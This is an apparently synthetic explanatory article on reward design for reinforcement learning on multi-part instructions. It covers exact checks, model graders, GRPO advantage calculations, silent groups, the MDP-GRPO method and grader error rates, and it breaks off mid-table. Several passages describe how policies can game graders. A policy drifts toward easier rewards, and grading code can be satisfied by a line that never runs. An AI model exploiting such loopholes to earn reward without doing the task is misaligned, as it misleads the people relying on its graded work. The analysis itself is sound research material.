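# Reward design for reinforcement learning on multi-part instructions: exact checks and model graders

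## What is a multi-part instruction, and how does reinforcement learning use a grade?

A multi-part instruction asks a language model for one piece of work that meets several conditions. For example, an office worker might ask for a summary of a contract in one paragraph, without legal terms, and with anything unusual at the top. Developers train models to meet such conditions partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a grader gives it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with high numbers become more likely. Researchers call the number the *reward* and the model under training the *policy*. The algorithm uses only the reward, so what the policy learns depends heavily on how the grader combines several conditions into one number.

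An instruction might ask for a product announcement that is under 120 words, has exactly three bullet points, gives the launch date, does not use the word "new", keeps a formal tone, and explains the product so that a beginner can follow. The product announcement is the *request*, and the six conditions that the response must meet are *requirements*. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, with one symbol for the task and another for the "constraints" on its output. Other papers call requirements "criteria". The distinction matters because a text can meet all six requirements and still be a poor announcement.

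The word limit, the bullet count, the launch date and the banned word are *hard requirements*, which a short program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google, 2023) lists 25 types of checkable instruction, and all four requirements match types on that list. The launch date counts as a required keyword once someone has set it, for example to 14 May. The formal tone and the beginner's explanation are *soft requirements*, which take understanding to check. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) bases the distinction on whether a requirement concerns surface form, such as format, or meaning, such as style.

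Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions can be checked entirely by a program, because of edge cases. Before the program can run, someone has to decide, for example, whether "brand-new" breaks the ban on "new" and whether "5/14" counts as the launch date.

### Three kinds of grader

Suppose the policy responds with this text:

> We are pleased to announce the Tern, a water filter for the kitchen tap. It will go on sale on 14 May.
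>
> - It removes chlorine and lead from drinking water.
> - It fits any standard tap without tools.
> - Its new cartridge lasts six months.
>
> Please contact our sales office for further details.

An *exact check* is a rule-based program that returns pass or fail on one hard requirement. The length check counts 51 words and returns a pass. A careless version that splits the text at spaces would count 54, because it counts the three bullet marks as words. That doesn't change the result here, but it would at 118 words. The bullet check finds three lines with a bullet mark and the date check finds "14 May", so both return a pass. The last check finds "new" in the third bullet and returns a fail. The four checks always give the same results for the same text, and they take very little computation.

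People can write such checks by hand, as Zhou and colleagues did for their 25 types, or a language model can write them. In Peng and colleagues' system, a model extracts the hard requirements from an instruction and writes a Python script for each. If a script crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again.

A *model grader* is a language model prompted with the instruction, the response and a question about the response. Papers also call it an "LLM judge" or "LLM verifier". For the water-filter text, it would probably return "yes" for both the formal tone and the beginner's explanation, perhaps with a line of reasoning for each, though two model graders can differ on what counts as formal.

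The question can cover one requirement or many. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a *checklist*, a list of the requirements in one instruction, each with its own verdict (the paper's term is "rubric"). One of its sample checklists is for a response that recommends hikes in the Ozarks. Six of the seven items get a yes, and the item on headers gets a no because the headers are bold but neither italic nor underlined. A *whole-response verdict* is a single pass or fail on all the requirements. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check the hard requirements and a model grader to give one pass or fail for all the soft ones together, which saves computing time. For the announcement, a checklist of six items should get five yeses and a no, and a whole-response verdict should be a fail, provided in both cases that the grader notices the word "new".

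A *preference reward model* returns something else again, a single score for quality. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same instruction in which a person, or another model, has marked the better one. The usual link between the pairs and the score is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big)$$

Here *x* is the instruction, *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. If A scores one point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so their absolute level is arbitrary. For example, the reward model that Pyatkin and colleagues used gave scores that averaged around 7 over a large set of responses.

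Such a model might give the water-filter text 7.8 for being polite and tidy, but that score wouldn't show that the text contains a banned word. Preferences have many dimensions, which the score has "squashed into one number", as the RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* puts it.

### From a grade to a change in the model

Many of the experiments on multi-part instructions use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO saves a lot of memory by replacing that network's prediction with the average reward of several responses sampled for the same instruction.

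The procedure starts with a group of *G* responses from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each question, while both Pyatkin and colleagues and the VERIF experiments used 16. The grader gives each response a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the *advantage* of response *i*:

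$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of the response and a negative one lowers it. Every token (the word or word fragment a model writes at each step) gets the same advantage as the whole response.

In this example, the policy writes four announcements, and the reward for each is the share of the six requirements it meets. Response B is the water-filter text.

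| Response | Requirements met | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +1.34 |
| B | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | +0.08 | +0.45 |
| C | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| D | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.186. Training makes A and B more likely, and C and D less likely. B becomes more likely even though it uses the banned word, because its grade is above the group's average. C meets four requirements, but its grade is below that average. In a weaker group, where the other three responses met three, three and two requirements, C would have had the highest grade and a large positive advantage. The advantage compares a response only with the other responses in its group, so if all four had earned the same grade, every advantage would have been zero.

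Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences in reward. If A still meets six requirements but the other three responses all meet five, the rewards lie closer together, the standard deviation falls to 0.07, and A's advantage rises to 1.73. A now has a larger advantage than in the first group, where it met three more requirements than the worst response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) discusses this side effect and a later proposal to drop the division. Many other changes to GRPO have been proposed, and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sorts the variants into those that alter the update and those that alter the sampling.

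For each token, the algorithm divides the token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that wrote the response, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. The policy is trained to maximize the result, within two limits. The first, a clip, stops the result from increasing once the ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, so a single batch cannot shift the policy very far. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a weight of 0.04, while Pyatkin and colleagues set the weight to zero in some of their runs.

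The formula works the same way wherever the rewards come from. Shao and colleagues took theirs from a trained reward model. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, allows either a reward model or a reward function, which can be any program that returns a number. All three kinds of grader can therefore be used, alone or in combination, but the same text can get very different rewards depending on how the grading is set up. The water-filter announcement scored 0.83 above. VERIF averages one pass-or-fail score for the hard requirements and one for the soft, which would give the announcement 0.5. By default, He and colleagues give 1 to a response that meets every item and 0 to any other, so the announcement would get 0.

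The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), in which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues replaced the reward model with a function that gave a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and none otherwise. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, half of them instructions with hard requirements. In September 2025, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) described the method as a leading way to improve models on mathematics and code.

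### Two ways to count success, and five benchmarks

Researchers measure the trained policy on benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts with a fixed method of grading. Two different scores are in use, and confusing them is easy. In the group of four above, the responses met 18 of 24 requirements, or 75%. Only one response of the four met everything, which makes 25%. For *m* prompts, where prompt *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* requirements and *s<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the response meets requirement *j* and 0 if not, the two scores are:

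$$\text{share of requirements met} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

$$\text{share of prompts fully met} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every factor is 1. A policy that met each of six requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all six on only 53% of prompts.

IFEval, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, has 541 prompts, most with one to three hard requirements, and uses exact checks throughout. It reports "instruction-level" accuracy (the share of requirements met, pooled over all prompts) and "prompt-level" accuracy (the share of prompts with every requirement met). Under strict scoring, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first and 76.9% on the second in 2023. Loose scoring repeats the checks after removing Markdown emphasis, the first line, the last line, or any combination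 of these, and accepts a pass on any version. This allows a response that opens with "Sure, here it is" to pass, but it can also pass one that broke a word limit.

Pyatkin and colleagues report that many models, some with as few as two billion parameters, score above 80% on IFEval, and they attribute this to overfitting on its 25 types of requirement. They built IFBench to test requirements that a policy has not practised. It has 300 prompts and 58 other types of hard requirement, such as a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions, and it also uses only exact checks. When it appeared in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50%.

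*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 820 instructions and adds requirements one at a time, from one up to five. Rules grade the closed-ended instructions, and GPT-4 grades the open-ended ones, which make up nearly half. The benchmark comparison in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) correctly lists both methods, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe FollowBench as model-graded throughout. FollowBench calls the share of prompts with every requirement met the "hard satisfaction rate" and the share of individual requirements met the "soft satisfaction rate", but these names are unrelated to the distinction between hard and soft requirements.

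*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 1,000 Chinese instructions with an average of 4.24 requirements each. GPT-4o grades each response against a checklist, including numerical items that a program could count. CFBench has more requirements per prompt than IFEval, and the gap between the share of requirements met and the share of prompts fully met is wider. When GPT-4o was the model being tested, those scores were 88.6% and 65.3%, falling to 81.6% and 43.8% on the harder half of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues add a third score that accounts for priorities, under which a response passes if it meets every primary requirement and more than 60% of the secondary ones.

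AdvancedIF, a benchmark from He and colleagues at Meta, has 1,645 prompts, many of them long conversations. Human experts wrote a checklist for each prompt, averaging between six and ten items depending on the category. OpenAI's o3-mini grades each item, and the only reported score is the share of prompts for which the response satisfies every item. GPT-5 had the highest score in the published comparison in late 2025, at 77.9%.

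Two different benchmarks are called IFBench. The one by Pyatkin and colleagues evaluates a policy. The one by Peng and colleagues, from *Agentic Reward Modeling*, evaluates a grader and is used in the VERIF experiments. It contains 444 instructions, each with one response that meets every requirement and another that breaks at least one, and the grader has to pick the correct response.

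## Why does a single score teach so little about the separate parts?

GRPO takes one number per response, so a grader's results on all six requirements must be combined into that number. Each kind of grader loses different information in doing so. The table below shows scores for four announcements for the water filter. A and B come from the earlier group. A meets all six requirements, and B uses the banned word. C satisfies all four exact checks, but it is slangy and full of filtration jargon. E is a new response that meets every requirement except the one on tone, because it opens with "Hey folks".

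| Response | Requirements it breaks | Exact checks alone | Whole-response verdict | Share of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | banned word | 0.75 | 0 | 0.83 |
| C | formal tone, beginner's explanation | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| E | formal tone | 1.00 | 0 | 0.83 |

Exact checks cover only four of the six requirements, so C ties with A. If these four responses formed a group, C would get an advantage of +0.58, the same as A, and B would get −1.73. The policy would learn to avoid "new" but nothing about tone or clarity, and the response that breaks the most requirements would become more likely.

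A single pass/fail score for the whole response covers all six parts if the grader notices every violation. But it gives B, C and E the same 0 that an empty response would get. The algorithm can identify what A did right only by comparing A's words with those of failed responses over many groups.

A preference score is more fine-grained than a verdict, but it is no easier to break down into the separate parts of the instruction. Suppose the reward model gives B 7.8 and E 7.1. The gap of 0.7 might reflect E's chatty opening, its length, or a bias the reward model learned from its training pairs. The score doesn't show separately whether a response used the banned word, so B could even outscore A if it reads more smoothly.

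### How often does a whole group fail?

The all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a response that meets every requirement and 0 to any other. If the policy meets each of *n* requirements with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a full pass is

$$P = p^n$$

With six requirements at 0.5 each, that is one response in 64. GRPO then needs at least one pass and one fail in the same group, because equal rewards make every advantage zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group without that contrast "silent". In a group of *G* responses its probability is

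$$P(\text{silent}) = P^G + (1-P)^G$$

The first term is the chance that all the responses pass and the second the chance that none does. For six requirements, the formula gives these shares of silent groups:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of a full pass | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 88% | 78% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 11.8% | 37% | 13% | under 0.1% |
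| 0.9 | 53.1% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In the top row, eight responses together meet about 24 of their 48 requirements. In 88% of such groups, the reward gives the policy no credit for any of the requirements they meet, and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model, if there is one, still affects the policy. Larger groups help but require more computation. The problem also shrinks as the policy improves, so it is worst for weak models and long lists of requirements.

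A success rate of 0.5 isn't unusually low. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to 12 requirements at a time, using only exact checks. On average, the models met a single requirement about 72% of the time, and each further requirement cut the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. With six requirements, the rate is therefore about 48%. Some of the 36 requirement types are harder than anything in the announcement (one requires a sentence that correctly states its own word count). But even GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, met all the requirements together less than half the time once there were seven.

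Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups are in mathematics, using 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of the problems would give a silent group at a group size of eight, and 17% would at a group size of 64. On 11.2% of the problems, the model had succeeded on all 64 attempts or none, and by the paper's accounting no group size helps with those.

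### What if the requirements depend on each other?

The calculation above assumes that the requirements are met independently, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If each of six requirements is met with probability 0.5, the chance of a full pass can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If the policy always met all six or broke all six, half the responses would pass, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight would have the same score for every response. If two requirements ruled each other out, no response would ever pass. The announcement has a mild conflict between explaining the product to a beginner and staying within 120 words.

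Vasileva measured the correlation between outcomes for 601 pairs of requirements. The average was +0.067, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both requirements always succeed or fail together. Just over half the pairs fell within 0.05 of zero. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between requirements that rely on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every requirement that depends on the sentence count.

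Even a weak correlation between requirements matters when a response must meet all six. The beta-binomial distribution is a standard way to model this correlation, and Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tried it in *When Instructions Multiply* as a predictor of joint success on up to ten instructions. Under this model, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair raises the chance of a full pass from 1.6% to about 3.4%, but the share of groups of eight responses that give no signal falls only from 88% to about 76%. The estimate is rough because Vasileva took one response per prompt, so the correlations show which requirements fail together across prompts, whereas GRPO depends on the results of several responses to the same prompt.

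Averages can also mislead. At eight requirements, Vasileva's models met each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If the results were independent, the models would have met all eight less than 0.1% of the time. Much of that gap probably comes from pooling strong models with weak ones and easy requirements with hard ones. A training set also mixes easy and hard prompts. The easy ones will supply most of the full passes, and under an all-or-nothing reward the policy will learn mainly from prompts it can already handle some of the time.

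### Equal fractions, different failures

The fractional reward, which is the share of requirements met, avoids most of this loss of training signal. If each response has an independent 0.5 chance of meeting each of six requirements, all eight responses in a group would get the same fraction only about once in 9,000 groups. But the fraction doesn't show which requirements a response met.

B and E both score 5/6, B because it uses the banned word "new" and E because it breaks the formal tone. In any group that contains both, they get the same advantage, and it applies to every word. In the earlier group of four, B's advantage of +0.45 raised the probability of "new" as well as that of "chlorine" and "14 May". If E had been in that group instead of B, "Hey folks" would have received the same advantage.

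Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, call this reward ambiguity. They also warn that a response with a higher score can still be worse on some requirements than one with a lower score. B scores 0.83 and C scores 0.67, even though B uses the banned word and C avoids it. An update that favours B over C therefore pushes the policy towards using that word.

How much does this matter over a whole training run? Some of it averages out. The expected fraction is the average of the separate success rates, so its gradient is the average of their gradients:

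$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla\, P(\text{requirement } j \text{ met})$$

Across enough samples, responses with "new" in them will score lower than similar responses without it, and the word will become less likely. On this view the ambiguity is mostly noise, and the cost is the number of samples that the policy needs to see through it. (The equation describes the plain reward, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.)

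Averaging doesn't remove a preference for easy requirements, because each one is worth the same sixth of a point however hard it is to meet. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model with two pass-or-fail rewards, one easier to earn than the other. They proved that if the combined score treats the two alike, training drives the policy towards the behaviour that reliably earns the easier one, even if the policy starts out favouring the harder one. They also trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for correctness and brevity. When they simply added the rewards, the model got at least one correct answer in four attempts on 22.0% of problems, compared with 58.1% when brevity counted only for correct answers. In the announcement, a policy might keep to the word limit by dropping the beginner's explanation, and it would score the same as if it had kept the explanation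 and exceeded the limit.

Responses with equal scores can fail different requirements, and one paper offers some evidence of how often this happens. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of points with a score that treats requirements like exam questions of varying difficulty. Among pairs of responses that met the same number of requirements, the new score gave different values to the two responses in 83.3% of pairs on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science one. The score depends only on which requirements a response met, so in at least those shares of pairs, the two responses failed different requirements. Training with the full version of this reward raised the share of requirements met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets, with one training run per condition. This modest gain is consistent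 with the idea that much of the ambiguity averages out.

### Three faults of group normalization

GRPO normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this step goes wrong when the reward is the fraction of a few requirements met.

They call the first *zero-variance collapse*, the silent group described above. The fractional reward makes this rare when responses vary, but a policy often repeats the same mistake. If all eight announcements describe the cartridge as "new" and are otherwise fine, all eight score 5/6 and nothing discourages the word. There would also be no training signal if each of the eight responses broke exactly one requirement, even if they broke different ones.

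Other researchers have proposed remedies for silent groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which used a one-parameter policy for each prompt instead of a language model, DAPO learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. *EP-GRPO* (2026) also lists RL-ZVP, which builds advantages for these groups from the policy's uncertainty about each token.

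*Low-variance amplification* occurs when the rewards differ slightly. Suppose one announcement meets all six requirements and seven meet five. The mean is 41/48, or about 0.854, so the best response is 0.146 above it. The standard deviation is about 0.055. The advantage of the best response is therefore

$$\frac{1 - 0.854}{0.055} \approx 2.65$$

and each of the other seven gets −0.38. Now suppose that the seven had scored 0. The mean would be 0.125, the standard deviation 0.331, and the advantage of the best response 0.875/0.331, which is again 2.65. The other seven would again get −0.38. In any group with only two distinct rewards, the size of the gap cancels out. If *k* of the *G* responses have the higher reward, each of them gets

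$$\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

which is √7 for one response in eight. The exact figure depends on the software. *MetaRubric* (2026), for example, uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1 and would give 2.47. The cancellation is the same.

In this example the update is in the right direction, since the best response is better than the others, but it is too large. One missed requirement in six moves the policy as much as the difference between a perfect answer and a useless one. If the grader was wrong about the missed requirement, its mistake gets the same weight. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's updates that rises as the variance of the rewards shrinks.

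Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, compared this effect for fractional and pass-or-fail rewards while training models to recommend films, books and music. In groups of eight, pass-or-fail rewards keep the scaling within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. Rewards that move in steps of 1/*n* can have a single step magnified *n* times, which would mean sixfold for the announcement, though the paper describes this amplification as a worst case. One of the runs with fractional rewards broke down, and after about 850 training steps its measured drift from the reference model had risen from 0.6 to 47. A different model trained on the same reward without trouble, with a control on response length.

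A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which restores the difference in size. The best announcement would get 0.146 in the first group and 0.875 in the second. But the division is also useful, because it gives relatively more weight to prompts on which the policy nearly always fails. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO reached a success rate of 0.99 on the hardest quarter of prompts, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88 in the same time.

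The last fault is *mean-centering blindness*. Subtracting the mean removes the absolute level of the rewards, so GRPO cannot distinguish a nearly perfect group from a nearly hopeless one. If one response scores 1/6 and seven score 0, the advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38, so a response that broke five of six requirements is reinforced as strongly as one that broke none. Dropping the division does not fix this, because the gap between the scores is a sixth in both groups.

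### MDP-GRPO

MDP-GRPO, the remedy proposed by Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, keeps the fractional reward and changes how the algorithm samples responses and computes advantages. Ordinary GRPO samples the whole group at one temperature, the setting that controls how random the policy's choice of words is. MDP-GRPO uses a range of temperatures, such as 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 for a group of four. The low-temperature samples show the policy's usual answer, and the high-temperature samples make it more likely that some response will differ in reward.

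The second change adds a fixed point of comparison. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues imagine a neutral policy that meets each of the *C* requirements with probability 0.5. Its average reward would be 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*C*). Measuring each reward against that policy gives a second advantage:

$$\delta_i = 2\sqrt{C}\,(r_i - 0.5)$$

For the announcement, δ is +2.45 for a response that meets all six requirements, +1.63 for five, 0 for three and −2.45 for none. Because δ doesn't depend on the other responses in the group, it keeps these values even when all the rewards are equal.

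The third change limits both advantages, the ordinary one (*z*) and the new one (δ), and makes penalties larger than bonuses. It borrows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of why people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Writing *v* for either advantage:

$$\tilde v_i = \begin{cases} 1.25\,\tanh(0.8\,v_i) & \text{if } v_i \ge 0 \\ 2.0\,\tanh(0.8\,v_i) & \text{if } v_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

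The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so no advantage can exceed 1.25 or fall below −2. The final advantage mixes the two, with a weight α of 0.2 on the fixed anchor in most runs:

$$A_i = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde z_i + \alpha\,\tilde\delta_i$$

An optional fourth change raises the penalty for drifting from the reference model, from 0.01 to 0.025, on responses with a negative advantage.

Putting the example groups of eight through these formulas gives the following advantages:

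| Rewards in the group | GRPO: best response | GRPO: the others | MDP-GRPO: best response | MDP-GRPO: the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1, seven at 5/6 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.21 | −0.25 |
| One at 1/6, seven at 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.63 | −0.85 |
| All at 5/6 | 0 | 0 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| All at 1/6 | 0 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The method now treats the first two groups differently, and the uniform groups produce an update. But in the third row, where all eight announcements contain "new" and score 5/6, all eight become more likely, banned word included. The anchor makes any response scoring above 0.5 more likely, so it restores a training signal but doesn't identify the shared mistake. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues also tried an anchor that follows the group's mean once the mean passes 0.5. It trained about as well as GRPO, or slightly better, but it would again give these eight responses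 an advantage of zero. A higher anchor, halfway between the group's mean and full marks, made the policy drift a long way and earn less reward.

They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 3,000 prompts, each with one to six requirements that were checked exactly. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model met every requirement, with a group size of eight. The last column shows the best result from any version that used only some of the changes.

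| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | MDP-GRPO | Best partial version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, IFEval | 45.1 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 65.8 (shaping only) |
| Gemma, their own test | 18.8 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 33.4 (anchor and shaping) |
| Gemma, FollowBench | 52.9 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 59.7 (anchor and shaping) |
| Llama, IFEval | 46.8 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 62.5 (anchor only) |
| Llama, their own test | 20.8 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 25.4 (anchor and shaping) |
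| Llama, FollowBench | 59.8 | 58.9 | 59.1 | 59.9 (temperatures only) |

MDP-GRPO beats GRPO in all six rows, but by at most 1.3 points on Llama. In every row, at least one of the four partial versions beats the full method, though picking the best of four after seeing the results gives the partial versions an advantage. On a test of 500 prompts, a score near 60% has a standard error of about two points, so several of these differences could be due to chance. The abstract reports a gain in full success of up to 5.0% on Llama, but the largest such gain in the results is 4.0 points, from the anchor alone.

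Varied temperatures seem to matter more in small groups. With four responses per group, Gemma trained with only that change fully met 30.6% of the prompts in the paper's own test, compared with 28.6% for ordinary GRPO with four responses and 29.0% with eight. On IFEval, however, four responses at varied temperatures gave 59.4%, below the 62.4% that GRPO achieved with eight. Varying the temperature could also increase drift from the reference model. No version did much harm to general knowledge, as measured by the MMLU benchmark.

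Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models and requirements that a program can check, and that their method adds several settings that may need retuning elsewhere. The method also does not resolve the ambiguity of equal fractions. Both advantages start from the same fraction, so B and E still get identical updates on every word. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) addresses that problem by estimating which words are responsible for each requirement.

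## How accurately do exact checks and model graders judge each requirement?

Graders make two kinds of error, which the examples so far have ignored. A *false pass* accepts a response that breaks a requirement, and a *false fail* rejects a response that complies. Exact checks judge hard requirements more accurately than model graders do, but they still make errors. A model grader's error rate depends heavily on how many requirements it judges at once.

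### Writing an exact check

To write an exact check, a developer picks a type of requirement, sets its parameters, and writes a rule that counts or matches something in the text. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, includes a sample prompt that requires at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The accompanying record lists two of the IFEval checks, one for bullets with the parameter 3 and one for length with the parameters 100 and "less than". A response earns the full reward if it passes both checks and no reward otherwise.

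Even this small sample probably contains a mistake. IFEval's list defines the bullet requirement as an exact number, and the record has no parameter for "at least". If the check follows the list, a response with four bullets fails even though it obeys the prompt.

The accuracy of an exact check for the banned word "new" in the product announcement depends on the matching rule. A search for the three letters would fail a text that mentions "renewable" materials. A search for the whole word avoids that error but passes "newly" and "newest", which the person who wrote the instruction may also have wanted to exclude.

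Formatting causes similar trouble. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the email fails a plain string match because of the asterisks. Loose scoring ignores such marks, and it raised the share of prompts fully met by 2.4 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 points for PaLM 2 S. But it can also skip the first line, so it would pass an announcement that uses "new" only in that line. The *AM-Thinking-v1* developers used strict scoring for their reward.

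Some of IFEval's own test cases are faulty. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a prompt that requires the character "#" at least four times, but the check can count only the letters a to z. Another prompt tells the model to avoid commas and to repeat a sentence that contains them, so no response can pass. Other prompts contain typing errors or don't match the check's parameters.

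How often do such errors occur? For *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, a human auditor reviewed 100 verdicts from exact checks and agreed with 92. All eight errors were false fails. Two came from a ban on the first person, because the check took "nos" for a pronoun when it was a contraction meaning "in the". Others came from a bullet check that didn't match the wording of the prompt and from an incomplete list of connecting words. The auditor overturned none of the 53 passes, but eight of the 47 fails, or 17%, were wrong. (With only 53 passes in the sample, a true error rate of up to about 5% among passes would still be plausible.)

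### Code from a model, and rules that test too little

For the VERIF training data, Peng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write the code that checks length, format and keywords. They inspected the scripts by hand and found almost no errors, which they attributed to the scripts' simplicity. Models are less reliable at writing harder checks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes a coding benchmark that had been accepting wrong programs. Language models wrote extra tests for it, but 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

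*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) uses a model to revise such code. One prompt provides the current set of checks with examples of their false passes and false fails, and instructs the model to identify the loopholes and excessive restrictions that caused them. A second prompt requests improved versions of the whole set, with a preference for repairing weak checks over adding more. The method requires someone to first label a sample of responses with the correct verdicts.

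A check can also run without error and still test only part of the requirement. The date check for the announcement looks for "14 May", so it would pass a text that says the price goes up on 14 May and never mentions the launch. *Veritas* (2026) describes the same fault in programs that grade AI agents on long technical tasks. A language model read about 43,000 lines of grading code for 82 tasks, and 158 of the defects it reported survived an independent attempt to refute them. One program grades a statistical analysis by searching the script for five text patterns, and a single line of code that never runs can satisfy all five. Another grades a list of genes but counts only the true genes when it computes precision, so wrong entries don't lower the score.

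Exact checks can return a partial score instead of pass or fail. Those in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) return a degree of compliance between 0 and 1, which gives a near miss some credit but doesn't help when the rule measures the wrong thing.

### Picking the better of two responses

Before training with VERIF, Peng and colleagues ran a pilot test of several graders on the IFBench that evaluates graders. The table gives the percentage of response pairs in which each grader picked the better response. The first two columns cover pairs in which the worse response breaks only hard requirements and only soft requirements, respectively.

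| Grader | Only hard requirements broken | Only soft requirements broken | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Model grader only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Model grader only (Qwen2.5-72B) | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

Most of these scores are well below the 50% that random guessing would get, probably because a tie counts as a miss. When two responses differ only in tone, code usually gives them the same result, and it scores 13.2%. If ties do count as misses, QwQ-32B's 31.5% on hard requirements means that it rarely told the two responses apart, not that it preferred the worse one.

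The model graders did worst on keywords and length, both of which can require counting. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because language models are generally weak with numbers. The combined grader, which divides the work as VERIF does, scored almost 30 points higher than QwQ-32B alone on the hard pairs. It still failed to pick the better response in about four pairs out of ten.

### How many violations does a model grader catch?

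In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used human labels to measure which way graders err, which a choice between two responses doesn't show. They used 100 instructions with hard requirements from IFEval and 100 with soft requirements from CFBench. Three experts judged the responses without seeing the graders' verdicts, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. The experts agreed closely on hard requirements (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on soft ones (0.78).

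Zeng and colleagues report two figures for each grader. Recall here concerns the bad responses:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{violating responses that the grader rejects}}{\text{all violating responses}}$$

A recall of 20% therefore means that four out of five violating responses wrongly pass. Precision usually means the share of accepted responses that comply, but Zeng and colleagues use the term more loosely and describe it as a rate of agreement with human judgement. In the table, "together" means the grader judged all the requirements of an instruction at once, and "separately" means it judged them one at a time.

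| Grader | Hard: precision | Hard: recall | Soft: precision | Soft: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
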